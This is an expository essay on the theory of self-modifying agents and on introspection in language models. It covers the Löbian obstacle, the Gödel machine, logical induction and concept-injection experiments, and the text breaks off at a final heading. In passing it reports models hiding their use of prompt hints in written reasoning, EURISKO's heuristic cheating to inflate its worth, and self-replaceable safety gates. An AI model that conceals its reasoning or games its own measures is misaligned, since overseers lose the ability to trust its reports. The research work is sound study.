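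Many goals involve achieving something rather than avoiding something. Fallenstein and Soares handle some of these by giving later rewards less weight, so the total stays finite. They can then compare two plans using a statement about every time t, which adds the reward a plan has produced by t to the most it could still produce afterwards. This lets the agent approve an unlimited sequence of rewrites, but the agent has to move to a different system each time, and the method works only if a program can compute the rewards and weights. They conclude that finding a fully satisfying solution is still an open problem.

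### Whether the Gödel machine can trust its searcher

The Gödel machine's target theorem compares switching to a rewrite with not switching, and either choice may leave a proof searcher running. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle therefore applies to the Gödel machine. If the rewrite is another Gödel machine with the same axioms, the present machine cannot prove that those axioms are consistent, let alone that the new machine's changes will be improvements.

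The machine must also consider what happens if it does not switch and its present searcher continues. It cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, the searcher could approve any rewrite, including, by luck, the best one possible. The machine therefore cannot prove that switching is strictly better.

In the earlier example with 1,000 steps left, a rewrite that doubled the solver's rate and kept the searcher was worth 2,740 points, because the searcher later found something better. A machine that cannot trust its searcher cannot prove this total, since the searcher might install something worthless instead. It can prove that the version without a searcher earns 1,980 points, but that may not justify switching. If its axioms do not rule out a lucky rewrite that earns 3 points per step from early on, not switching could be worth nearly 3,000.

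The machine can still prove some target theorems. If it can show that its searcher is too slow to finish any other proof within the machine's lifetime, then not switching means continuing with the old solver, which it can evaluate. Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is harder to prove useful than it seems. If the gain comes from giving the solver more time, the machine may be able to prove it. If the gain comes from finding later rewrites sooner, the proof must show that those rewrites will be good, which brings back line 4. The obstacle therefore affects exactly the changes that would make self-improvement recursive. Schmidhuber's utility function counts the value of later rewrites, but it does not provide a way to prove that they will have any.

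A limited lifespan does not automatically remove the problem, because Löb's theorem also has a version for proofs of limited length, which Andrew Critch published in 2016.

### Assertible instead of true

Löb's theorem still allows some kinds of trust between agents that reason alike. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues described programs that play a game in which each gains by betraying the other. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof in T that the other cooperates. Let p be "both cooperate". If T proves p, both programs will find a proof and cooperate, so T can prove □p → p from their code. By Löb's theorem, T then proves p, so both programs cooperate. This works because the programs' rule makes p true once there is a proof of it, whereas a proof that opening the reservoir's gates is safe does not make it safe.

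Weaver (2013) proposes a more general repair in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. His machine M may perform an action once it has verified a sentence A. M builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same system. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, M can infer only that A is provable, so it has to check the whole proof itself, even though it can already infer that the check will succeed.

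We could let M act on "A is provable" as well as on A. This helps with the assistant but not with every similar case. M may be able to prove "A is true or A is provable" but not either half. Or M may need "A(n) for every number n" when it can prove only that each instance is provable. For example, a system can prove that, for every n, it has a proof of "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". But it cannot prove that no number encodes such a proof, because that would prove its own consistency.

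Ignoring every mention of provability also fails. Peano arithmetic, a standard system for whole numbers, proves that if it proves its own consistency, it also proves that 0 = 1. Removing both mentions of proof leaves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver instead uses the notion of an *assertible* sentence, one that a person has a perfect rational justification for asserting. His axioms include the principles that if A, then A is assertible, and that the consequences of assertible sentences are assertible. He leaves out the reverse step, from "A is assertible" to A. He also does not assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. The resulting system proves that all of its theorems are assertible, and that its consistency is assertible. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system never proves that its theorems are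 true.

M can therefore act on "A is assertible". Weaver proved that if the original arithmetic is sound, the extended system never proves that a false arithmetic sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that the sentence is assertible, and so on. An agent that acts on such proofs about arithmetic will not act on a falsehood, so it cannot put off pressing the button forever.

However, a countdown reappears with a chain of successors. If the successor also acts on "A is assertible", the first agent can prove only that it is assertible that A is assertible, which is one layer more than its own rule accepts. An agent that accepts up to seven layers can approve a successor that accepts six. A rule that accepts any number of layers does not solve this, because the agent cannot name in advance a number that covers every proof its successor might find.

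### Trusting one's own probabilities

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. But probabilistic reasoning has its own paradoxes. Let L be the sentence "I give L a probability below one half". A reasoner that knows what probability it gives L cannot be consistent. If that probability is below one half, the reasoner should be certain that L is true, and if it is one half or more, the reasoner should be certain that L is false.

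Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász proposed a solution in 2013. They proved that a reasoner can know its own probabilities to any finite precision, as long as it does not know them exactly. For example, it can give L a probability of exactly one half and be certain that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, without being sure whether the probability is below one half. The reasoner can therefore describe its own beliefs in its own language with almost no loss of accuracy.

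Their proof shows that such an assignment of probabilities exists but gives no program that computes it. The assignment also does not solve the problem of the button, because Fallenstein showed that an agent based on this system can procrastinate in almost the same way as one that relies on proofs. This result is the strongest evidence that the paradox comes from trusting later reasoning rather than from some detail of formal proof.

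*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, does provide a program. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates. It works like a market where traders buy and sell bets on statements, and the probabilities are the prices. The program sets the prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. As a result, the probabilities have many of the properties of good reasoning in the long run.

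One of these properties is a form of self-trust. Suppose the program gives a 10% probability to the statement that the billionth digit of √2 is 7, knowing that it will have time to work out the digit later. Assuming that its later self will give the statement more than 95%, the program now gives it at least about 95%. It trusts a conclusion it has not yet reached and cannot yet predict. Löb's theorem does not block this, because the program relies on its later self's probabilities only approximately and never claims to be infallible.

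This result solves more of the problem of belief than of the problem of action. It holds only in the limit, so it guarantees nothing about any particular day, and the program is far too slow to use. It also concerns the same program's later beliefs, whereas an agent that builds a successor has to trust another program's decisions. Demski and colleagues add that the program's early probabilities can be almost anything, which is a serious flaw if an agent has to plan with them.

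### The dispute over whether the obstacle matters

The Löbian obstacle can arise even when the successor is easy to understand. In the reservoir example, the agent knows the successor's code completely and can prove exactly which rule it follows. Programmers already verify programs, despite Rice's theorem, by writing them in a form that is easy to check, but this does not show that the obstacle is unimportant in practice.

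Program verification suggests a way to limit the problem. For his 2009 thesis, Jared Davis built Milawa, a theorem prover that starts with a small, simple proof checker and uses it to approve more powerful ones. For each new checker, Milawa proves that the simple one could have proved anything the new one accepts. This claim is about what can be proved, not about what is true, so Löb's theorem does not prevent it. People who trust the simple checker can then trust the whole series. The agent at the reservoir could improve its proof searcher in the same way without weakening its standards, but it would still have to take the soundness of T on trust, as its builders do.

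A broader objection is that proofs about the world rest on uncertain assumptions. If the reservoir's sensors are wrong once in a thousand readings, a proof of Safe(b) provides much less than certainty. An agent that already accepts this risk seems to have little reason to refuse a successor for lack of a proof of soundness.

Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but reply that it is a natural one for reasoning about source code. They expect self-improving systems to use it when they need very high confidence in a successor. The need for confidence grows with the number of rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the agent's goals, the chance that at least one of a thousand does so is about 63%. Proof could make errors in the code much rarer. But the objection is right to the extent that proof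 would not help with a false assumption about the world that every generation inherits.

They also reply that similar problems appear without proofs, as Fallenstein's result about probabilities shows. I find this more convincing for the procrastination paradox than for the Löbian obstacle. An agent that accepts a successor because the successor did well in tests never needs line 4, but it can still put off an important task because it expects a later version to handle it.

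### Results since 2025

Demski and colleagues drop the requirement of proof and ask when an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to change itself. Many familiar decision rules do give the agent a reason to. Suppose a perfect predictor of the agent tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor gives it $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. If it foresees this before the toss, it has a reason to rewrite itself as an agent that pays.

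*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in, so it pays. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it. They find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that plans everything at once has no later decisions to trust.

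Another version chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic but can leave the agent's choices poorly coordinated. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, the expected payoff is $4 for red and only $2 for green, so it presses red and may miss the $10. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself to coordinate its choices.

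Demski and colleagues exclude such conflicts, make several further assumptions, and prove that this version also has no reason to modify itself. The agent knows which rule it will use later but not which action the rule will select, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean Principle. However, it comes close to violating the principle by assuming that the agent values "whatever I choose there" at least as highly as the best choice actually available. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

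A later set of notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this assumption by allowing an error of up to ε. The error does not grow in the proof, so no self-modification can look better by more than ε. If ε is 5 points, the agent may still prefer a rewrite that appears to gain 3 points. To remove that incentive, the error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all the self-modifications it might consider.

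These theorems also address a different question from the reservoir example. They give conditions under which an agent has no motive to change itself, whereas the agent in that example has a good reason to build a faster successor but cannot justify doing so. In the strongest theorem, a self-modification can only set the agent's response to one situation. It cannot make the agent think faster, which is the kind of improvement a self-improving machine would most often seek. Demski and colleagues present their results as sketches and expect even the next versions to be "woefully unrealistic".

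Moser and colleagues study automated gates and class the Löbian obstacle as a related difficulty. They treat a gate that checks proofs as sound by construction because they assume that its proof system is sound. People can make that assumption about a gate that stays fixed outside the program. If the program may replace the gate, however, it has to justify the assumption from within, and the Löbian obstacle returns.

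## Self-knowledge in systems that are trained rather than programmed

The agent at the reservoir can read the rule that its successor follows. Most AI systems today contain no such readable rule, because nobody writes their methods. A training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, until the system does its task well. The weights and the short program that runs them are a complete self-description, and a system could receive a copy of its own. But no line in a file of weights states a method the way the chess program's text states that a queen counts as 9. Gemma 3 27B, a language model discussed below, has about 27 billion weights, and researchers usually have to experiment to find out what any group of them does. To know its own methods, a trained system must also discover them, or pick up the knowledge in training.

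### A robot that inferred its own shape

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson of Cornell University described a robot that experimented on itself to learn the shape of its body. It had four legs, eight motorised joints with an angle sensor on each, and two sensors for the tilt of its body. Its program started with the number of limb segments but no information about how they fitted together. It repeated four steps:

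1. The robot moves its joints, at first at random, and records how its body tilts.
2. The program searches for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way.
3. It looks for a movement about which the 15 simulations disagree as much as possible.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program returns to step 2 with the new reading.

Suppose one simulated body has a segment attached to the trunk and another has it attached to a leg. A movement for which both predict a tilt of 5 degrees cannot show which is right. If one predicts 5 degrees and the other 20, the measured tilt will count against at least one of them.

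After 16 movements, the program used its best model to search in simulation for a way to walk, which the robot then used. By comparison, learning to walk by physical trial and error takes hundreds or thousands of attempts. When the lower part of one leg came off, the program resumed the four steps, now varying only limb sizes. It found that one leg was shorter and worked out a new gait that kept the robot moving forward.

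Bongard and his colleagues ran this version and two others, which chose their movements at random, 30 times each. All three used 16 movements and about 250,000 simulations. The version that chose its own tests found the correct arrangement of limbs notably more often, and its models were more accurate on average. The researchers then generated 30 gaits from one good model and tried them on the real robot. The gaits generally carried it forward, though not exactly as far as predicted, while 30 random movement patterns showed no such trend.

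The robot could not check its model against its true shape, so it needed another sign that the model was accurate. Runs whose 15 models agreed more tended to have more accurate models, but the correlation was only 0.425. The researchers chose the run with the most agreement for the walking tests, so those results show what a good self-model allows rather than what a typical run achieves.

The robot's self-model covers its body but not the program that does the modelling. The builders also chose the form of the model, a simulation of limbs and joints, so they could see at a glance whether it was right. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for what a language model does when it answers a question.

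### Why fluent self-description is weak evidence

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, in a series of layers. The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, while its activations change with every token and make up its internal state. Later steps use the activations of earlier ones, so a model could in principle report on them. But nothing in the design ensures that such a report is accurate, whereas 3-Lisp gives a reflective procedure the program's actual state.

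Training text contains many descriptions people have written of their own thinking, and a model can learn from them to describe processes that never took place inside it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but usually did not acknowledge them in their written reasoning.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

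- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" fails this condition if it is only repeating what it learned in training.
- The influence is internal. A model that reads its own strange output and concludes that something is wrong with it does not qualify.
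- The model represents the state as a state of its own before reporting it. If researchers stimulate a model to say "love" and it completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word, it may have had no such representation.

*Introspection* below has roughly this sense, unlike in the work of Zhang and colleagues, who use the word for self-simulation. Some researchers also require *privileged access*, meaning that the model knows something about itself that an outsider with the same evidence could not work out. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) recounts how Song and colleagues argued for this requirement in a study of whether models can infer the setting that controls how random their word choice is. The setting does cause the model's report, but anyone who reads the erratic text could reach the same conclusion.

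### Predicting one's own answers

In 2024 Binder and colleagues used behaviour to test whether a model has privileged access to itself. They trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model predicted the first model's behaviour, which suggested that the first had information the records did not contain.

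Song and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. A model may predict itself well because it resembles itself, just as one chess program might predict another that uses nearly the same rule. To show self-access, a model must predict itself better than this similarity would lead us to expect. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than similarity could explain.

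This means that beating one other model is not enough, but it does not refute the earlier result, because the tasks were different and, as Lederman and Mahowald note, some of the models that failed were fairly small. Lindsey concludes that models have an advantage in modelling themselves because their own learned concepts are available to them, but that these experiments do not show that models are aware of their own processing. A model could answer "What would you say?" by starting to work out what it would say, much as the program in an earlier section answered "predict double 7" by running a copy of itself.

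Other experiments test whether a model can describe habits that researchers have trained into it. Lindsey describes work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices called themselves risk-seeking when asked. Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to make decisions by giving randomly chosen weights to different attributes, as a buyer might count the price of a flat twice as heavily as its size. The models could report these weights fairly accurately without first observing their own choices. Such a report comes close to a readable statement of a learned rule, though the researchers had trained the rule into the models and knew what to ask about.

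### Inserting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, developed a more direct test, which the company first published in October 2025. The researcher puts a model in a known state instead of guessing what state it is in. To find the activations for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a list of numbers called a *concept vector*. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the vector to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

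A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly. With 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. Without an injection, it and the other released Claude models made no false claims in 100 trials. If the true rate of false claims were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 trials, so guessing does not explain the successes. The 20% may be slightly inflated because Lindsey chose the layer and strength that gave the best result.

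Most trials failed. With a weak injection, the model usually failed to detect it. In one case where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. With a strong injection, it either wrote about the concept as if it were real or produced garbled text.

Injection might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes". Lindsey tested this by asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no" and found no increase in "yes" answers. He also asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. Under injection, the share of "yes" answers rose from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested introspection, so counting "yes" answers would have greatly overstated the ability.

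Another experiment tested whether a model uses such information unprompted. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word into the model's response, then asked whether it had meant to say that word. Normally the model called it an accident. If he had injected the matching concept before the word, the model more often said the word was intentional and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting a different concept, or the matching one after the word, did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, and changing them could mislead it.

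### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, running nearly 88,000 injection trials. They counted only coherent answers.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a thought, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named it correctly, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
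| False claims without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen misnamed the injected concept, it guessed "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". If the models had partial access to the concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect a disturbance but not its content. They suggest that a correct name appears mainly because the injected vector keeps making that word more likely. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, detection fell much less than correct naming did.

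Lindsey's 20% success rate includes only trials in which the model both detected the vector and correctly named its concept. If the vector itself supplied the name, only the detection was introspective.

Qwen's tendency to answer yes also inflates its detection rate. At many layers, it claimed that another model had received an injection as readily as it claimed to have received one itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It said yes to the original question more often than to these, so some detection remains after subtracting the bias, but the rate is lower than the headline figures.

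Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found evidence that some of the content of a model's internal states reaches its reports. They injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, which by default denied that anything had happened. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false claims rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its guesses about which of nine concepts had been injected carried 1.05 bits of information, compared with about 3.2 bits for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald object that the identification test does not clearly separate recognising a concept from becoming more likely to say its name.

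*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injected vectors. Some internal features respond to a wide range of these vectors and suppress what the paper calls gates, features that otherwise make the model answer "no". A largely separate part of the model, in later layers, names the concept, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's view.

In the same experiments, the ability depended on training after the initial stage of learning to predict text. Before this training, Gemma's answers reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, detection appeared when its developers trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones, although this training had nothing to do with injected thoughts. Training also seems to suppress the ability. When the researchers removed the activation pattern behind Gemma's refusals,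 the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the rate of false reports rose from zero to 7.3%.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) applies Lindsey's four conditions and also concludes that models process information about their internal state before deciding whether to express it. Singh and colleagues are more doubtful. They found that models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input. A model may therefore be detecting an anomaly without representing it as its own state, and Lindsey says his experiments give only indirect evidence on this point.

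### Eight models that could not tell

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) looked for the same ability in eight smaller models, with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, and did not find it. Ferrara altered one part of a model's computation while it worked on an ordinary test question, then asked the model whether anything had changed. For comparison, he asked the same questions after sham runs in which he altered nothing.

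The score measures how often an altered run receives a higher "something changed" rating than a sham run, with ties counting half. Perfect detection scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In a set of 11,216 paired trials, the models scored about 0.5007. Ferrara also showed statistically that any real advantage over guessing was smaller than 0.0015, which is more informative than failing to find an effect.

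The models' activations contained information about whether a run had been altered. In the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength of his changes, a simple statistical test on the activations identified altered runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. The test made no errors on new cases when applied just before the model's answer. One Qwen model always gave the same answer to "Did anything change?", but it expressed less confidence in that answer after an alteration. As a way to detect alterations, its confidence scored 0.647, while its answer scored 0.5, which is no better than chance.

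Ferrara's results conflict with the earlier ones less than they appear to. The clearest positive results come from larger models, and Ferrara altered single attention heads (small components that pass information between tokens) and other internal features as well as whole activations. Size may not be the full explanation, because *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that removing refusals improved detection even in models with as few as 8 billion weights. A gate that holds the answer at "no" would produce what Ferrara saw, a signal that is present in the activations but missing from the models' answers. He did not test the largest models and leaves open whether they would do better.

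### Training a model to report on itself

If the signal is present, training may be able to connect it to the answer. Ferrara tested a model trained to report injected vectors. It correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, with vectors that were not used in training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, adding one small trained set of numbers to Gemma raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false claims. Training also made Plunkett and colleagues' models better at reporting their decision weights.

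*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* reports that Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model needs significantly less training data to learn to explain itself than to learn to explain another model. This suggests an advantage for self-explanation, but does not by itself rule out the similarity that Song and colleagues described.

High accuracy after training can also be misleading. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only to give correct reports often used a shortcut. Suppose researchers train a model to report an internal measure of its confidence. If this measure is usually low on long questions, the model can learn to report low confidence whenever a question is long. Its reports will be mostly accurate but will not depend on the internal measure, which the paper calls *causal bypass*.

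Their remedy is to change the internal value during training and reward the model for reporting the changed value. In the example, a long question would sometimes be paired with high confidence, so the shortcut would give the wrong answer. Models trained this way reported their internal signals more accurately, especially on data unlike the training data. Like the robot's choice of movements, the method uses cases where two explanations predict different results, but the robot chose its own tests, while researchers chose the model's.

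### Representations that a model can put into words

These experiments test whether a model can report a particular state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) examines which internal states a model can report at all. It mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeats key tests on other Claude models.

They built a tool called the J-lens, which translates the activations at one layer into a ranked list of words. In slightly simplified form, it calculates

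lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h)).

Here h is the list of activations. The matrix J describes how a small change in h affects the model's final layer, at the current token or a later one, averaged over a thousand prompts. W turns the final layer into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging picks out words the model could be ready to produce in many contexts, rather than only the word it is about to produce in this one.

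Each token has its own direction in the activations under this lens. Gurnee and colleagues call the states that combine a small number of these directions, usually 25 at most, the *J-space*. It accounts for no more than about a tenth of the variation in the activations but strongly affects what the model reports. In one test, the model thought of a sport and then named it. When the researchers replaced "soccer" with "rugby" in the J-space, the model answered "rugby". They also split the vectors for whole concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

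The J-space also contains reasoning steps that never appear in the output. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model had "spider" in its J-space before it answered 8. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, swapping the intermediate answer changed the final answer as predicted in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

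Other processing takes place outside the J-space. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When it was asked how long a line was, the number appeared there and the model answered 46. The researchers could change that answer to 65 by swapping numbers in the J-space, but the same swap did not move the line breaks. A model can therefore use information skilfully in a task without using the copy available for report. This would help explain why a model can do something well but give a wrong account of how it does it.

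The J-lens selects for words a model is disposed to say, so some connection with verbal report is built in. The results on reasoning and line breaks are more surprising because the definition does not guarantee them. The lens detects only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so the J-space approximates what the model makes available.

The results also do not establish introspection in Lindsey's full sense. A model can report the content of its state, such as the sport it has chosen, without representing that state as its own. Gurnee and colleagues also injected concepts and found that the model named them in most trials. But the researchers had started the model's answer with a claim to have detected something, so they tested whether it could name the concept, not whether it noticed the injection.

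The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which information becomes conscious when many separate processes can use it. Gurnee and colleagues claim a similarity of function and take no position on whether a model has experiences. They note that the brain's workspace relies on signals looping back, while a language model computes each token in a single pass through its layers. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary by two neuroscientists, written after several exchanges with Lindsey. Anthropic revised its report during those exchanges, partly in response to the neuroscientists' questions. The commentary provides expert scrutiny from outside the company but does not independently replicate the findings.

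### The four abilities in trained systems

The chess program at the start of this history separated self-description, reflection, improvement and grounds for trust. Trained systems have them to very different degrees:

| Ability | The robot | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | A readable model of its body | Complete in the weights but unreadable; partial in what the model can report |
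| Reflection | Present for its body, absent for its program | Partly present and unreliable |
| Improvement through self-knowledge | A new gait after damage | Untested for introspection |
| Grounds for trust | Agreement among its models, a weak sign | Absent from the model; researchers supply them |

There is some evidence that trained models have one part of reflection, the ability to change how they proceed. In one of Lindsey's experiments, models copied a sentence while told either to think about aquariums or not to think about them, and the concept was stronger in their activations when they were told to think about it. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new concepts from its J-space largely undid the improvement. So what a model is ready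 to say about its conduct can affect that conduct, which is a form of the causal connection Smith asked for. But people chose the principles and carried out the training. None of these experiments shows a model examining its own method and finding a general fault in it, as the chess program did with its captures.

Researchers have studied self-improvement less directly. Zhang and colleagues' survey of attempts at self-improvement cites evidence that language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes do worse after revising it. In those experiments, the models could reread their answers but not consult their internal states. The self-rewriting coding agents described earlier did improve, but they used test logs rather than introspection. It is therefore still unclear whether better introspection would make a system better at improving itself.

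Trust is the weakest of the four. Suppose that half of all runs contain an injection and that Gemma detects 10.8% of the injections with no false claims, as it did before the researchers removed its refusals. If it claims to detect a thought, there almost certainly is one. If it answers "no", the probability of an injection falls only from 50% to 47%, so that answer is little evidence that nothing is wrong, and examining the activations directly would be a better check.

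## Why the formal analyses came when they did

Turing, Good and Minsky described machines that improve themselves decades before anyone proved much about such machines. In a survey, Ren, Schmidhuber and colleagues say that Good's intelligence explosion had no mathematical or algorithmic framework when he proposed it. Logicians have formally studied reasoners with beliefs about their own beliefs since 1960, but formal work on agents that change themselves is mostly recent.

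The second group has early exceptions. In 1964 the logician John Myhill turned von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton into an abstract theory of machines that use a symbolic description to make copies or variants of themselves. In the mid-1990s Schmidhuber and his colleagues built learners that could modify their own policies, with a "success-story algorithm" that undid changes that had not increased their rate of reward. Unlike the Gödel machine, these learners evaluated a change after making it. If a learner earned 1 point per step before a change and 0.8 after it, it restored the earlier version.

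| Date | Result or system | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1931, 1955 | Gödel's second theorem, Löb's theorem | What a formal system can prove about its own proofs |
| 1938 | Kleene's recursion theorem | Programs that use their own text |
| 1960–63 | The knower paradox, Montague's theorem | Reasoners that know about their own knowledge |
| 1964 | Myhill's theory of self-reproduction | Machines that build copies and variants |
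| 1978 | FOL | A prover with a theory of its own proofs |
| 1982 | 3-Lisp | Programs that redirect their own running |
| 1985–86 | Moore, Perlis, des Rivières and Levesque, Smullyan | Reasoners with beliefs about their beliefs |
| 1994–97 | Success-story algorithm | Learners that undo changes to themselves |
| 2003 | Gödel machine | A program that rewrites itself after a proof |
| 2013 | Löbian obstacle, Weaver's assertibility | Approving a successor that reasons the same way |
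| 2016 | Logical induction | Trusting one's own later probabilities |
| 2025–26 | Demski and colleagues, Moser and colleagues | Motives for self-change, limits of automatic gates |

The logic of self-belief is decades old, but most theorems about whether an agent should change itself or approve a successor date from 2003 or later. 3-Lisp falls between the two, because its programs could change how they ran, but Smith proved nothing about when they should. Löb's theorem came 58 years before the obstacle named after it, and the Monterey conference on reasoning about knowledge came 17 years before the Gödel machine.

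### The mathematics was ready

The necessary mathematics existed decades before these analyses, so a lack of it cannot be the main reason for the delay. The Löbian obstacle requires only Löb's theorem and an agent that acts on proofs, and AI has had theorem provers since 1956. The ingredients of the Gödel machine are also old. Schmidhuber takes self-reference from Gödel's 1931 paper, and his search through short programs extends a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. The machine's utility is an expected sum of rewards, a quantity central to the theory of sequential decisions that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. The proof of optimality takes only a few lines, so a logician with an interest in AI could probably have written it by the late 1970s.

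Someone could have stated the basic problem of self-trust as soon as Löb's theorem was known. Some later attempts to solve or avoid such problems, including logical induction and Fallenstein's infinite series of systems that each trust the next, needed new mathematics.

### Weak programs and vague questions

Minsky's explanation in 1966 was that the programs of the day were not quite smart enough to work on themselves. Sixty years later, Ren and colleagues similarly write that earlier systems had to search "vast, low-level spaces of assembly-like code or raw synaptic weights", whereas language models can propose changes in ordinary language, which leaves far fewer candidates to consider. Friedberg's random programs, which learned more slowly than chance, support this account of the practical failures.

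The lack of capable programs is a less convincing explanation for the missing theory. Turing described a universal computer in 1936, before anyone had built one, and von Neumann described a floating automaton that nobody ever built. The Gödel machine appeared in 2003, when no one could build it, and ten years later Steunebrink was still working on the part that would reason about the running program.

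Researchers also had a suitable case to analyze by the early 1980s. After one of EURISKO's heuristics learned to cheat, Lenat put some code out of the program's reach, but he did not ask the general question of which parts of itself a program can safely change. According to Ren and colleagues, Schmidhuber pointed out in 1987 that EURISKO's success depended on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive heuristics. In the same work he proposed evolving the learning procedures themselves. At least one person therefore went from a program's practical failure to a more general theory, but he took another 16 years to reach the Gödel machine.

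Another possible reason is that the idea of a self-model was too vague to prove anything about. Minsky said as much in 1965, when he called his notion of a model too crude to support a technical theory. But Kleene and von Neumann had already shown exactly how a program or a machine can contain its own description, and the Gödel machine needs little more than that. One of Schmidhuber's example axioms concerns a computer that keeps the address of its next instruction in a 64-bit pointer. In words, it states:

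*If the pointer holds n at time t, and no jump or overflow is due, then it holds n + 1 at time t + 1.*

Statements like this one, together with the program's initial text, let the machine reason about its own future steps without anyone first having to decide what counts as a self-model.

The idea of improvement was vaguer. The Dartmouth proposal did not define it, and Good had a measure for only one kind of data. Lenat gave each heuristic a number for its worth, which a heuristic could inflate. Schmidhuber made the idea precise by requiring the programmer to supply a utility function. This leaves the hard part to the programmer, but it gives the theorem a defined quantity to refer to. Economists and mathematicians had used such functions since the 1940s, so the vagueness looks like a habit the field could have avoided. This is an inference from the dates, because none of the founders explained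 why they left the term undefined.

### Where the researchers went

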